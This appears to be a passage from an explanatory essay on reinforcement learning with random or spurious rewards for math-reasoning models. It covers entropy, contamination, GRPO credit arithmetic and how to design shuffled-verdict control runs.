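A policy can score higher just by becoming more certain. Suppose it answers correctly 70% of the time on two thirds of the problems and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 50%. If it came to give only its most common answer to each problem, and that answer was right in the first group and wrong in the second, it would score 67% without having learned anything new about any problem. Researchers measure this kind of certainty by *entropy*, which is lower when a policy concentrates its probability on fewer outputs.

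The explanation fits Chen and colleagues' runs with clipping, where entropy fell steadily, but not their runs without clipping, where entropy rose and accuracy often improved anyway. Their other experiments show that lower entropy is not sufficient for improvement either. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models gained on the same problems. Making a policy more certain of its most common answer cannot help if that answer is usually wrong.

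Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the strength of the model decides who benefits from random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* similarly links such odd results to how often a model can already solve the task when it has several attempts. To explain the connection, Chen and colleagues consider a group of $G$ rollouts of which $n_c$ are correct. With a perfect grader, the scores of the correct rollouts exceed the group average by a total of

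$$n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

Random rewards divert some of this credit to wrong rollouts. Chen and colleagues calculate the average loss as $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which shrinks as the number of correct rollouts, $n_c$, rises above half of $G$. They infer that random rewards damage strong models less, so strong models are more likely to improve.

But random rewards lose as much credit as a perfect grader would provide. In a group of 16 rollouts, both amounts are 4 units when eight rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The average signal that remains is zero in both cases, as it must be when $J$ is zero. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain. The variance of its loss is also smaller, which explains why its accuracy fluctuates less during training, but the calculation gives no reason for accuracy to rise.

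Chen and colleagues' experiments still bear on whether contamination explains the gains. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping, so the effect is not limited to Qwen models. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination cannot account for the gains, but they note that both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The starting score may also be too low, because models of this kind write very long solutions and the limit of 8,192 tokens may have cut some off before they reached an answer.

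Results for the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are a better argument against contamination as a complete explanation. The model may well have been trained on the same test problems, but it did not achieve similar gains in Chen and colleagues' runs. Contamination may be one of several ways a model can have ability that its starting score does not show.

The explanations are partly compatible. A model may already be able to use memorized problems, code and a familiar answer format without doing so consistently, and clipping, falling entropy or random drift during training could make it use them more. There is much stronger evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had such underused abilities than that any one of these mechanisms brought them out. The AIME 2025 results and Wu and colleagues' arithmetic tests give little reason to think that random rewards taught it new mathematics.

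### Random rewards as a control

A rising benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a grader provided useful information. If Shao and colleagues had published only the run with true rewards, readers might have credited the grader with all 29.1 points of improvement. But random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, which leaves 7.7, about a quarter of the total, that depended on which answers were right. This subtraction is rough, since gains from different causes need not add up, but it gives a more realistic estimate of the grader's contribution.

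The same problem affects studies of noise tolerance. Suppose a model gains 21 points from any reward and another 8 from accurate grading. If heavy noise halves the gain from accurate grading, the total falls only from 29 to 25 points, so the training method looks robust even though half the benefit of accurate grading is gone. Experiments on Qwen's mathematics models may therefore understate how much grading errors harm other models. The summary accompanying the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as a control.

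A control run with random rewards should keep the model, prompt, problems, algorithm and number of updates the same. Shuffling the real grader's verdicts within each group would be a stricter control than flipping a fair coin for each rollout, because GRPO's advantages depend on how many rollouts in a group pass. If two of eight rollouts passed, two chosen at random would receive the passes. Every group would keep its pass rate and its set of advantages, but the passes would no longer depend on which rollouts deserved them.

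One control run is not enough because results can differ so much between seeds. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one real run and one control run has a standard error of 7 points, nearly as large as the 7.7-point gap. With five runs of each kind, the standard error falls to about 3 points. The test problems should be newer than the model. The untrained model should also have a prompt that suits it, or both runs may gain from better formatting, which would hide a difference in ability.

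Shuffled verdicts can also help identify biases in things other than accuracy. Suppose a coding policy writes faster programs during training. If this happens with the real verdicts but not with shuffled ones, the cause is something that affects the grader's verdicts, such as a time limit that slow programs often exceed. If programs become faster in both cases, the grader's criteria cannot be the main cause, and the next things to check are clipping, the model's existing tendencies, and batches that close before slow rollouts finish.
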